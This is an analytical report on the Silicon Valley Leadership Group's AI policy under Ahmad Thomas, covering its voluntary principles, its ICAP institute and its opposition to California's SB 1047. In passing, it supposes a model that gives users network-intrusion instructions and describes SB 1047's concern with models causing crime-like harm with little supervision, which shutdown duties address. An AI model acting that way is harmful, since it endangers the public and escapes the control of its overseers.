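# The Silicon Valley Leadership Group under Ahmad Thomas and its stance on AI regulation

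## The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, its members and Ahmad Thomas

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG) is a business association in San José, California, that lobbies local, state and federal government on behalf of Bay Area employers. David Packard, co-founder of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, started it in the late 1970s. Ahmad Thomas, a former investment banker and Senate aide, has run it since August 2020. SVLG says it supports responsible AI, and it opposed both of California's main bills on the most powerful AI models: SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025.

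### From manufacturers' group to technology lobby

In the summer of 1977, according to SVLG's *Media Kit* (2021), Packard invited 32 business leaders to lunch to discuss the energy crisis, education and the workforce. They found that their companies had the same problems and formed an employers' organisation that day, the Santa Clara County Manufacturing Group. Many profiles, including Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG)*, date the founding to 1978. SVLG has used both years, and its current *About Us* page gives 1977. The group later became the Silicon Valley Manufacturing Group and took its present name in March 2005.

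For most of its history, SVLG worked on regional matters, starting with traffic, housing and energy. It led ballot campaigns in 2000, 2008 and 2016 to extend the BART rail system to Silicon Valley, and earlier ones to build Highway 85. Some of this work meant asking voters for higher taxes and tolls. SVLG's account of its history also suggests that it does not oppose state regulation on principle. It says it was the first major business voice to support AB 32, California's 2006 law on greenhouse gas emissions, and that it helped defeat a 2010 ballot measure that would have gutted the law.

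SVLG took up technology policy gradually. The Hewlett Foundation's *Silicon Valley Leadership Group Foundation* (2017) describes a $30,000 grant made that October to SVLG's charitable arm for a five-month project to bring companies and legislators together over technologies three to five years away. In May 2022 SVLG's general counsel, Peter Leroe-Muñoz, presented the testimony *Businesses’ Experiences with CCPA Responsibilities* (2022) to the state agency that enforces California's consumer privacy law. But a biography that the California Citizens Redistricting Commission (2022) posted that September still listed SVLG's special priorities as diversity and inclusion, climate change and infrastructure. AI became a leading priority later, and in 2025 SVLG was describing its AI policy arm, the Institute for California AI Policy (ICAP), as its flagship.

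### Ahmad Thomas

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (2020) announced Thomas's appointment on 23 July 2020, effective 10 August. He succeeded Carl Guardino, who had been chief executive since January 1997. San Jose Inside's *Silicon Valley Leadership Group Names Ahmad Thomas as CEO* reported that Guardino was leaving to run government affairs at the fuel-cell company Bloom Energy. Thomas became the group's fourth chief executive in more than four decades.

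Over a decade at the bank Barclays, Thomas arranged borrowing for infrastructure and social projects and led the teams that handled municipal bonds for the state of California and for Silicon Valley. Thomas was a lead banker on deals worth nearly $15 billion. One of them, for the healthcare charity HealthRIGHT 360, was by SVLG's account the first issue of "social bonds" for a nonprofit in the American municipal market. Before Barclays, Thomas advised Senator Dianne Feinstein of California on tax, financial services, the federal budget and labour. Thomas first dealt with SVLG in that job, and helped develop five bills that became law around the 2008 financial crisis, including the S.A.F.E. Mortgage Licensing Act.

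The priorities that SVLG announced for Thomas in 2020 were housing, transport, education and racial equity, and did not include AI. SVLG also set a target of supporting more than $1 billion a year in affordable housing, renewable energy and social infrastructure. The first initiatives followed these priorities. Under the "25x25" pledge, member companies committed to diversity goals, and another programme offered start-ups discounted membership.

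By September 2025, SVLG had shifted its emphasis from equity to competitiveness, though its mission statement still promises a more equitable and inclusive future. *SVLG Announces Historic $1.4 Million Investment from San Francisco 49ers* (2025) set out an agenda called "Future Forward", with four parts: business competitiveness, partnerships between companies and government, infrastructure and talent (including data centres), and California's "global leadership in AI", which the group assigned to ICAP. A month later, *SVLG Strengthens Operational Excellence with Another Industry Hire* (2025) reported that the first phase was nearly complete and that the group had hired a chief of staff to carry out the second.

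### Members, board and money

SVLG says that its members "collectively provide nearly one of every three private sector jobs in Silicon Valley". It made this claim when it had more than 390 members, again in 2020 when it had 340, and again in September 2026. Between the last two, it put its network at 300 companies in an item about a programme begun in December 2023. The claim deserves some caution because the fraction has stayed the same while the membership shrank, and the statements give neither a method nor a date for the count. SVLG has also claimed that its members contribute more than $3 trillion to the world economy, but the 2026 version of that claim gives no figure.

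The jobs claim also covers many employers with little direct stake in AI law. SVLG describes most of its members as technology companies, and its public member list includes Cisco, SAP, ServiceNow, the chip-design firm Synopsys and the AI start-up Stack AI. The list also includes Coca-Cola, Southwest Airlines, the San Jose Sharks and several community colleges.

Which members would an AI safety bill reach? SB 1047 and SB 53 both concerned frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer produces such a model by training it: software feeds in enormous amounts of text and other data and, step by step, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes. Engineers often estimate it for a language model as

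$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens},$$

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. One trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens come to about 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Under SB 53 a frontier model is a foundation model, one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can count it before anyone has measured what the model can do. It is only a rough guide to how capable or dangerous the model will be.

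Few companies work at that scale, and some of them have seats on SVLG's board. In September 2026, SVLG's *Board Leadership* page listed directors from Google and Meta, which both build general-purpose models at the largest scale, and from IBM, Adobe and SAP, whose AI businesses rely more on smaller models and on products for other companies. Google's director also sat on the smaller executive board. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia had no one on the board, but they may still be dues-paying members, since most members have no board seat.

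Technology companies make up a smaller share of the board than of the membership. Of some forty directors, well over half came from banks, accounting and law firms, hospitals, universities, utilities and other businesses outside the technology industry. Three came from news organisations that cover the region: the *San Francisco Chronicle*, the *San Francisco Business Times* and Bay Area News Group. When SVLG takes a position on an AI bill, two of the companies that build the largest models have had a voice in its governance, but so have many directors whose employers mainly buy and use AI, and the board list alone does not show whose view prevailed.

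Jed York, chief executive of the San Francisco 49ers football team, was due to step down as SVLG's chair at the end of 2025, and SVLG had planned to announce new board leadership that December. On 8 September 2026 the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (2026) named as chair Tarkan Maner, president of the cloud-software company Nutanix and a longtime SVLG board member. The executive board had chosen Maner unanimously on 11 August, and the full board ratified the choice on 3 September. Maner also chairs the California Innovation Foundation, SVLG's new charitable affiliate. In the same announcement SVLG wrote that it was well placed to bring in investors and "the next generation of AI leaders", which suggests that it sees room to grow among AI companies.

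Members fund most of SVLG's work. The group has four membership tiers and sets dues by a company's global revenue, regional presence and size, but it does not publish the amounts. It is a business league under section 501(c)(6) of the federal tax code, a tax-exempt organisation that may lobby for its members' common interests. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *The Silicon Valley Leadership Group*, its revenue fell from $6.0 million in 2019 to $4.06 million in 2023, and it ran a deficit every year from 2020 to 2023. In 2024 it took in $4.22 million and returned to a small surplus, though its liabilities still exceeded its assets. The 2024 return, reproduced in Siviq's *The Silicon Valley Leadership Group*, lists nearly all of that revenue under "program services", which normally includes dues and event income. SVLG had 17 employees that year.

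The 49ers, which SVLG's chair ran, gave the group $1.4 million in 2025. That equalled a third of SVLG's revenue for the previous year, and SVLG called it the largest investment in its history. SVLG said part of the money would help ICAP expand.

### How the group acts on a bill

A California bill goes first to a policy committee in the house where it began, the Senate or the Assembly. Before the hearing, organisations register their positions by sending letters to the committee, and its staff list these registered positions in the analysis that legislators receive. Committees that handle spending may then take up the bill before the full house votes, and the process repeats in the other house. An organisation can change its position at any stage as legislators amend the text.

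An organisation that registers "oppose" rejects the bill as written and promises nothing in return for changes, while one that registers "oppose unless amended" names the changes it wants and offers to drop its opposition if the bill's author accepts them. It may then go neutral rather than support the bill. "Oppose unless amended" can also make a position sound more moderate than it is, because the requested changes might alter a few definitions or remove the core of the bill. Only the organisation's letter shows how far the changes would go.

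Later records can obscure that distinction. CalMatters' *Silicon Valley Leadership Group*, a page in the news outlet's database of the Legislature, bases SVLG's positions on bills on testimony and written submissions, but lists them only as "Support" or "Against". An "Against" could mean either kind of opposition. The database also has no data for 2019 to 2022.

SVLG lists coalitions and industry partnerships among its regular methods, alongside its own work on bills. Letters often have several signatories, and a coalition letter shows that all of them accepted a shared position, but not who wrote each argument or how strongly each signatory holds the position.

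At a bill's hearing, a few lead witnesses argue for and against it, and other groups usually give only a name, an organisation and a position. SVLG sends its own staff to hearings. On 30 April 2025, for example, Kris Rosa spoke for SVLG before the Local Government committee on SB 79, a bill to allow more housing near public transport. In its *2025 Select Member Snapshot* (2026), SVLG listed "advanced SB 79" among the year's results for members and claimed credit for "blocking measures that threatened innovation" in AI, without naming those measures.

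SVLG does much of its advocacy outside legislative hearings. On its *Advocacy* page, it says it takes small groups of companies, which it calls "pods", to meet policymakers and agencies, and brings legislators to briefings at members' offices. On its annual Advocacy Day, 13 May in 2026, members meet legislators and administration officials in Sacramento. On an earlier trip, SVLG took more than 35 member companies to see over 50 legislators and two of Newsom's senior staff, chiefly about housing, transport and tax. One stated aim of this work is to "mitigate regulatory overreach". SVLG also uses access as a selling point. On its *Member Impact* page, it offers companies the chance to build relationships with officials and names Newsom among its past speakers.

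If both houses pass a bill, it goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Organisations write again at this point to ask for one or the other, and a group that lost every vote in the Legislature can still see the bill stopped, as when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. SVLG has good relations with the governor's office, at least in public. Newsom supplied a warm statement for the announcement of Maner's appointment, as did two members of Congress and two state legislators.

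SVLG's spending on lobbying in Sacramento is harder to establish. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report their total lobbying spending each quarter, but not how much they spent on each bill (CalMatters, 2024), so the filings would not show what SVLG spent against SB 1047 or SB 53. A search for SVLG's quarterly totals found none. The closest figure is from its 2024 federal tax return, which lists $81,885 in lobbying and political costs that its members could not deduct from their taxes. Federal reporting rules differ from California's, so this figure cannot be used as the Sacramento total.

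SVLG is small compared with the biggest lobbying spenders. The Western States Petroleum Association, an oil industry group, spent $10.1 million on lobbying in the summer quarter of 2024, more than twice SVLG's revenue for the whole year. But SVLG's budget understates its members' reach, because large companies also lobby directly and through other associations. LAist reported that Google alone paid the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, $7 million to lobby on its behalf.

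## Voluntary AI principles and a policy institute, 2023 to 2026

SVLG's own AI policy began with a committee of member companies, announced on 25 May 2023 in *Silicon Valley Leadership Group Announces Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. SVLG gave the committee the job of "demystifying" AI for the industry, the public and policymakers, and of showing how the technology improves people's lives. Johnson & Johnson co-chaired it with Google, which was represented by Javier González, its head of government affairs for California.

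The Responsible AI Working Group met state legislators and their staff on 29 August. Amazon and the law firm DLA Piper joined the co-chairs, according to SVLG. The companies described uses of AI in medicine and elsewhere, and the legislators asked about jobs, training, and criminals who were already using deepfakes and cloned voices to defraud people. The companies said AI should be human-centric, explainable and equitable, and these became three of the group's five published principles.

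### The five principles

The working group released its framework on 2 November 2023. In SVLG's *Silicon Valley Leadership Group's Responsible AI Working Group Unveils Framework for Policymakers* (2023), the association credited the text to the working group and member companies and named no outside authors, although it had invited universities and other experts to contribute in May. The principles are:

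- Human-centered: designers should consider how people will use AI and how it will affect them, with the objective of keeping humans in control as the final arbiter.
- Explainable outcomes: explanations of a system's results should "strive to be accurate" and suit the user, and people should know when AI is involved.
- Equitable: AI should avoid perpetuating unfair biases and should respect the norms of the communities that use it. Training data should be rigorous, and comprehensive enough for its purpose.
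- Secure: developers should protect systems from unauthorised access or use, keep sensitive information confidential and run security checks at several levels.
- Risk mitigation: laws and regulations on AI should be balanced, and should weigh its potential benefits against the challenges of different uses.

SVLG offered the framework as a nonbinding guide and did not ask members to sign it, report on their compliance or submit to an audit. It set no measures or penalties. An outsider could check one item, whether a chatbot tells its users that it is a machine, but SVLG asked only for "a level of transparency" and did not specify what level. The item on risk mitigation concerns how legislators should write laws and does not address companies' conduct.

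SVLG has not always restated the principles accurately. In an article on federal AI policy that autumn, it wrote that *outcomes* should be accurate, whereas the framework called only for *explanations* to strive to be accurate. These are different standards, because a system can accurately explain how it reached a wrong answer. SVLG's standing web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the original, weaker wording.

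Suppose a developer is two weeks from releasing a powerful general-purpose model. In the company's own tests, the model sometimes gave users working instructions for breaking into a corporate network. The developer wants to follow SVLG's framework.

To be human-centered, the developer must think about who will use the model and who could be hurt. It could do that in a memo and still release on schedule. If the model can act by itself, such as by sending emails or running code, the developer should aim to keep people in control, but decides which actions need a person's approval. For explainable outcomes, the developer should label the product as AI and try to make the model's explanations accurate. It need not publish the worrying test results or show them to anyone. To be equitable, it should check its training data and look for unfair bias, using whichever tests and pass marks it prefers.

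The security principle comes closest to addressing the problem. It clearly covers a thief who tries to copy the model, but it may not cover a paying customer who asks the model for help with hacking. The developer could treat that request as "unauthorized use" because its terms of service forbid hacking, or it could read the principle as covering only intruders. Even under the broader reading, the developer decides how often the model may fail before release becomes unacceptable. The risk mitigation principle, where a reader might expect a rule about dangerous test results, doesn't require the developer to do anything.

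So the developer could release the model on time, tell nobody about the tests and still reasonably say that it had followed the framework. Federal policy already went further. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI three days before SVLG published its principles. Under that order, the government required developers of the most powerful systems to report their safety test results, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The developer could still have released the model, but officials would have known about the problem.

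The framework is more useful to a hospital or bank that is buying an AI product and can ask the vendor about bias, confidentiality and labelling. Many SVLG members are in that position, and the framework, whose stated subject was the responsible deployment of AI, is a reasonable checklist for them. As a substitute for law on frontier models, it would not change who makes the most important decisions.

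### Thomas's case for understanding first

For much of 2023, Thomas argued that policymakers should understand AI before they regulate it, and that companies should help them do so. In SVLG's *Statement* on Governor Newsom's September order on generative AI, which told state agencies to study the technology and its risks, Thomas acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about its effect on society. In SVLG's *Statement* on its own working group that month, Thomas promised more meetings with policymakers "to ensure they understand this incredibly complex and innovative technology."

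Thomas was most supportive of voluntary measures. In July, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In SVLG's *Statement* on the agreement, Thomas called it a big step in the right direction, identified the four named companies as SVLG members and said he hoped others would adopt the same standards. The commitments included security testing before release, which SVLG left out of its own framework that November.

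Thomas also welcomed Biden's executive order. In SVLG's published response, he highlighted the order's support for new standards, tools and tests, and praised its attention to bias, workers and competition. He did not mention the duty to report safety tests, so the statement is weak evidence that SVLG would have accepted mandatory reporting. The question soon became less important at the federal level because President Trump's administration rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the legal blog Privacy World.

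Thomas was more skeptical of the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and sets stricter rules for the higher levels. In a December 2023 issue of the newsletter SV-AI, *A New AI Institute, GenAI's Cost Savings, and the EU AI Act*, he argued that overly broad rules would be hard for companies to follow and would slow innovation. He also argued that the method for classifying systems was unclear, and that the technology would have advanced by the time the rules took effect, which would not be until 2025.

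The last objection is the strongest, because AI did change quickly. But legislators can revise a law, as the EU has done. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reported in August that the first major amendment to the Act was coming into force. Thomas could fairly reply that companies bear the cost of preparing for rules that then change. The objection would also count against almost any AI law, whenever legislators passed it, unless AI began to change more slowly.

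Thomas instead wanted leaders to take their time and work with industry, arguing that other states tend to copy California, so a mistake in Sacramento would spread. Peter Leroe-Muñoz, SVLG's general counsel and the working group's chairman, made a similar case that autumn in *California Plants Artificial Intelligence Flag*, which warned against a "rush to regulate" and praised Newsom's order for studying the technology first.

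Thomas had good reason to want legislators to understand AI before regulating it. They were preparing at least a dozen AI bills for 2024, few of them had technical training, and much of the relevant knowledge sat inside companies. But those companies had a stake in the result and could choose what to show. A legal duty to disclose test results would also have educated policymakers, without depending on companies' goodwill. Thomas also never said how anyone would know when legislators had learned enough, so his argument could justify waiting indefinitely.

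### ICAP, from "unified voice" to staffed institute

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG) announced ICAP on 18 December 2023. According to the launch text in the World Economic Forum's *Institute for California AI Policy*, ICAP would be the technology industry's "unified voice" on AI in Sacramento, and through it SVLG and its members would "make our voice heard". A steering committee would lead work in education, policy engagement, research and bringing experts together. Policy engagement meant making the case to legislators and regulators for responsible AI principles "that don't hinder innovation".

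ICAP's first programme combined teaching and lobbying. SVLG's *Silicon Valley Leadership Group Unveils I-CAP's Education and Advocacy Initiatives* (2024) lists plans for members-only meetings with the lawmakers who wrote important AI bills, visits for local officials, an expert advisory board and research on the future of technology jobs. Companies would also show state leaders the benefits of their products at a demonstration day.

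ICAP then hosted SVLG's Advocacy Day in Sacramento on 6 March 2024. SVLG had scheduled eight legislators, Newsom's deputy chief of staff and two senior state technology officials. Afterwards, SVLG concluded in *Actively Engaging in the Fourth Industrial Revolution (Artificial Intelligence)* (2024) that companies should reach policymakers before the "concrete hardens" around AI policy. It also endorsed more openness about who uses data to train models and how, which was more specific than anything in the five principles.

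SVLG's planned 2024 fellowship became a teaching project. In its fellowship announcement, *Silicon Valley Leadership Group's Institute for California AI Policy Announces First-Ever AI*, SVLG said that two graduate researchers would write an AI and machine-learning curriculum with staff at Foothill and De Anza, two community colleges near San José. The Deloitte Foundation supported the work. SVLG now counts the curriculum as ICAP's first success and calls it California's first at the community-college level.

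For nearly 21 months, ICAP had no dedicated employee apart from such fellows. In that time SVLG opposed SB 1047, and it opposed SB 53 for most of that bill's passage. It held another Advocacy Day with ICAP on 11 March 2025, which Microsoft hosted and the robotaxi company Zoox sponsored. SVLG (2025) listed Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, among the speakers, and promised to pursue "market-moving policies that support our members' priorities".

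On 8 September 2025, SVLG (2025) announced ICAP's first hire, Ruby (Mengyu) Han, a Berkeley policy graduate whose duties included supporting the group's efforts to shape AI legislation. Ziyang David Fan followed on 28 October as the first executive director. Fan, who is also SVLG's senior vice president for technology and innovation, had worked on government relations at PayPal and led digital trade at a World Economic Forum technology centre. SVLG (2025) said that Fan would lead a seven-person ICAP team, and that the team and the rest of SVLG would together form California's "premier AI advocacy and market-making entity". Seven people would be a large commitment for an association that had 17 employees in 2024. A policy brief ICAP published three months later named only three staff as contacts, so the seven may have included vacancies, fellows or people with other duties.

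ICAP's current work is mostly about using AI. Its policy fellow Jake Brymner studies how local governments can adopt the technology. *A California Strategy to Leverage Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Public Service Delivery* (Brymner, June 2026) sets out a strategy for improving services and managing the risks. According to SVLG, Brymner drew on existing research, interviews, survey findings and public examples. A second project aims to give policymakers, residents and employers better information about changes in the workforce.

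ICAP also runs an AI Academy for policymakers with the California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit that advises the state. SVLG's *Advancing California's AI Dialogue* describes the academy's showcase in Sacramento, where SAP demonstrated AI for warehouses and utilities, and Intuitive Surgical explained how machine learning informs the design of its surgical robots. Researchers from UC Santa Cruz presented their work, and Adobe and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also took part. SVLG's account lists no union, consumer group or AI safety organisation among the participants, so policymakers could learn a lot there about what AI does well but would need to look elsewhere for a critic's view.

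### Is ICAP non-partisan?

SVLG's current page, *Institute for CA AI Policy*, presents the "unified voice" as part of ICAP's past and describes ICAP today as "a trusted, non-partisan platform" where the public and private sectors meet. Even if true, this tells a legislator little, because a business lobby can easily avoid taking sides between political parties. Being non-partisan also doesn't make ICAP independent of the companies that fund SVLG, and the evidence suggests it is not. Its director is an SVLG executive, its staff work for SVLG, and SVLG describes no separate board that could protect a finding that members disliked.

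ICAP's role is clearest in its own advice to companies. In *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future*, Fan (2026) told business leaders that getting involved in a bill early, through bodies such as SVLG, ICAP or the state Chamber of Commerce, works better than opposing it at the last minute. Fan also wrote that a group from many industries carries a different weight than technology companies alone, and suggested that companies propose their own standards for data-centre energy use as "alternatives to prescriptive regulation". The advice is candid and sensible, but it is closer to what a lobbyist would tell clients than to what a neutral convener would say.

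The brief goes beyond promotion. Fan gave a fair account of the distrust between Sacramento and industry, in which policymakers suspect that companies only want to avoid regulation, companies think that legislators overreach on subjects they do not understand, and neither side listens fully to the other. Fan reported that California had 43% of American technology layoffs in 2025 and warned that the state's retraining systems were not ready for large-scale displacement by AI. The brief also urged companies to help develop suitable rules "rather than simply opposing regulation".

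A newer SVLG project has a similar double purpose. In May 2026, the group created a task force on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. The task force sits alongside ICAP in the technology department that Fan runs. *Silicon Valley Leadership Group Announces Agentic AI Task Force* (2026) promises a glossary, criteria for responsible deployment and help for workers, all useful to legislators new to the subject. It also promises to move the debate from "reactive restriction to proactive enablement", so the group has already decided what legislators should conclude.

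### The California Innovation Foundation

SVLG launched the California Innovation Foundation on 28 August as its "philanthropic and educational research arm" (SVLG, 2026). The foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity that is legally separate from SVLG, but the same people control both. SVLG's executive board governs the foundation, and Thomas runs it day to day. Member companies and board members committed the initial funding.

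SVLG did not mention ICAP in the announcement and has published no formal link between ICAP and the foundation, but their work overlaps. The foundation's first major task is to represent employers in the Bay Area K-16 Collaborative, a network that connects schools and colleges with jobs. In January, Fan's brief had presented SVLG's role in the same network alongside ICAP's work on the workforce. ICAP also has charitable roots, since the older SVLG Foundation announced its creation in 2023 and ran the community-college fellowship.

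Tax law gives SVLG a reason to keep the two apart. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity, and many philanthropic funders prefer to give to one, but a charity may do only limited lobbying. SVLG, as a business league, has no such limit. The new foundation could house ICAP's curriculum work and workforce research, but SVLG itself would have to run any sustained campaign for or against an AI bill.

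## Opposition to SB 1047 in 2024

SVLG opposed SB 1047 from at least May 2024 until Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener had introduced the bill on 7 February, and it went through ten rounds of amendments, according to FastDemocracy's list of versions. Several objections that were fair in the spring no longer applied to the text that reached the governor.

### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered very few models. A model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at average market prices. The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which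 would rise only with inflation.

The bill's main safety duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

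SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. Developers would have had to follow the protocol and publish a copy, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before release, they would have had to assess the model, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

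SB 1047 would have required the developer of a large enough model to judge whether it could enable an attack on something like a power grid, and to withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. Under SVLG's voluntary framework, a developer could release a model on schedule and keep the test results private, even if the model sometimes helped users break into networks.

An independent auditor would check each developer's compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Developers could not stop employees from taking safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against those who did. This protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and it applied to warnings about dangerous models even if the developer had broken no law.

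The Attorney General could sue over any violation and seek damages or a court order. Fines for breaching the safety duties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the computing cost of training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

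The bill had been quite different in March. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describe two earlier versions, the second including the changes the Assembly committee proposed in June. CalCompute, in the last row, was a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

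| | March | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or large-scale fine-tuning | The same, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
| Safety standard | Rule out hazardous capabilities before training, or adopt extra safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
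| Shutdown | A "kill switch" | Altered copies only if the developer controls them | Only models and copies the developer controls |
| Audits | "As appropriate" | Independent, from 2028 | Independent and annual, from 2026 |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board and no division |
| CalCompute | The state creates it | The state creates it | A report on how to create it, if funded |

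THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the August amendments limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat. Legislators also dropped a requirement that developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Most of the changes favoured developers, although they brought the audits forward by two years.

### SVLG's letters and registered position

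SVLG joined the opposition after others had organised it. On 26 March, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) sent senators a letter against the bill on behalf of a coalition of trade associations. SVLG did not sign the letter, and the Senate Judiciary Committee did not list it among the bill's opponents at the 2 April hearing.

SVLG had joined the opposition by 8 May. Peter Leroe-Muñoz signed for it on a letter from ten groups to the Senate Appropriations Committee, published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association. The groups argued that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses, exposed developers to liability for other people's misuse, and duplicated federal work. Much of the letter repeated the March one word for word, so SVLG was mostly adding its name to arguments that other groups had already made.

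The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1. For the Assembly hearing on 18 June, committee staff listed SVLG as opposing the bill outright. Two other business groups, BSA and California Life Sciences, chose the milder option of "oppose unless amended".

In late August, SVLG and seven other groups sent Newsom a letter asking him to veto SB 1047. The other signatories were the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, R Street Institute and TechFreedom. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) dates the letter 27 August. Chamber of Progress published *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) on 28 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill. On 6 September, CalChamber (2024) sent Newsom another veto request, with SVLG among its 14 signatories.

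All of SVLG's known letters on the bill were joint, and the only statement it made on its own came from Thomas after the veto.

### The August letter's arguments

The eight groups objected mainly that SB 1047 regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They wanted laws that punished people who did harm, and they quoted eight members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control what users do.

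The bill regulated development but did not require developers to control every user. It required reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled. Punishing the culprit does little about a mass-casualty attack that has already happened, and doesn't address a model that causes harm with little human direction. The congressional letter was dated 15 August, before the Assembly's amendments. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the changes had added flexibility and clarity, though they still saw substantial problems.

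The objection is stronger for open models, which anyone can download and alter. The bill required developers to consider what others might do to a model after its release, when the developer could no longer intervene. In its September letter, CalChamber compared this to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car. That overstates the duty, because the bill did not require a guarantee or impose automatic liability. But a cautious company might still have decided against releasing a large open model. Committee staff said downloaded models would contain no kill switch, but this did not address the concern about what others might do to them.

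The groups next called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. Supporters of the bill largely accepted that fact. Encode Justice, one of its sponsors, wrote that models of the size it covered did not yet publicly exist. But the lack of catastrophes from weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones, and waiting for an example would mean acting only after mass casualties had occurred. The Center for AI Safety, which also backed the bill, cited a warning from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had said it was no longer obvious that the next generation would be unable to cause catastrophic harm.

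The groups also cited research concluding that models like ChatGPT cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if that was true of the models of 2024, it did not rebut the case for the bill, because a person can use a model to plan a cyberattack without the model learning anything on its own.

The groups predicted that compliance costs would be burdensome and that it would be unclear which models the bill covered. They objected that a state agency could revise the definition, and that cloud computing has no real average price because large customers negotiate discounts. The lack of an average price was a real problem for models near the $100 million threshold, but the bill let developers make their own reasonable assessment of the cost, and the agency could not lower the dollar threshold. Falling prices would have taken models out of the bill's scope. The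 thresholds of $100 million and 10^26 operations imply a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. If that price halved, a developer could use almost twice as many operations before the bill applied.

Wiener replied, in the Senate committee's analysis, that the duties fell on a "very small handful" of developers and that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have "zero new duties". The Assembly committee's staff called the requirements "not onerous" and noted that developers already claimed to perform similar risk assessments. Both were describing earlier versions of the bill, but the final cost thresholds were no lower. Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly if a large developer had withheld a model they wanted to build on. The groups did not estimate how often that would happen, or what compliance would cost the few companies the bill covered.

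The groups wrote that some of the bill's mandates "exceed even those of the EU AI Act" but did not name any, which makes the comparison hard to test. Annual outside audits and the shutdown requirement are plausible examples. But the EU's law covers many ordinary uses of AI, whereas SB 1047 applied to a few very large models, so some stricter requirements would not make it the more burdensome law overall. The Assembly committee's staff responded to the general charge by saying that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines.

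The groups' last complaint, that legislators had reduced CalCompute to a "mere feasibility study", was accurate. The final bill required only a report on the cluster's costs, governance and design, and only if the Legislature provided money. Chamber of Progress had praised CalCompute in the spring while opposing the rest of the bill. But the reduction was a reason to restore the cluster, and a veto would end the study as well.

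### "Fully aligned with the aims"

On 30 September, Thomas applauded the veto in *Statement from SVLG CEO Ahmad Thomas on Veto of California AI Bill*. He said SVLG had been "fully aligned with the aims of the proposal" but that the bill could create "unnecessary burdens" for companies working on medicine, disaster prevention or climate change. He promised SVLG would keep working with lawmakers on a balanced approach, partly through ICAP.

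Whether SVLG shared SB 1047's aims depends on how broadly they are described. Almost everyone in the debate wanted AI to be safe, but the bill specifically aimed to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophe. A month earlier, SVLG had told Newsom that those catastrophes were theoretical and the bill "needless", which is difficult to reconcile with being fully aligned with that aim.

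The amendments also addressed several complaints SVLG had endorsed in May by removing the perjury provision, the Frontier Model Division, and a requirement that developers judge a model's safety before training it. SVLG still opposed the bill. Opponents could reasonably answer that their main concerns, liability and the compute threshold, remained.

Some evidence supports Thomas. The May letter applauded the bill's intent, and in September the signatories told Newsom that they would support "something similar" by executive order or in a bill the next year, perhaps based on federal safety standards. That offer was more definite than anything in the August letter, but it did not specify which duties the groups would accept.

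### The evidence for a "chilling effect"

Thomas also said SVLG had shared the concern that SB 1047 would have a "chilling effect" on responsible AI development. He offered no evidence, and his examples were weak, since a company using AI in medicine would have had no developer duties unless it trained or fine-tuned a model at enormous cost.

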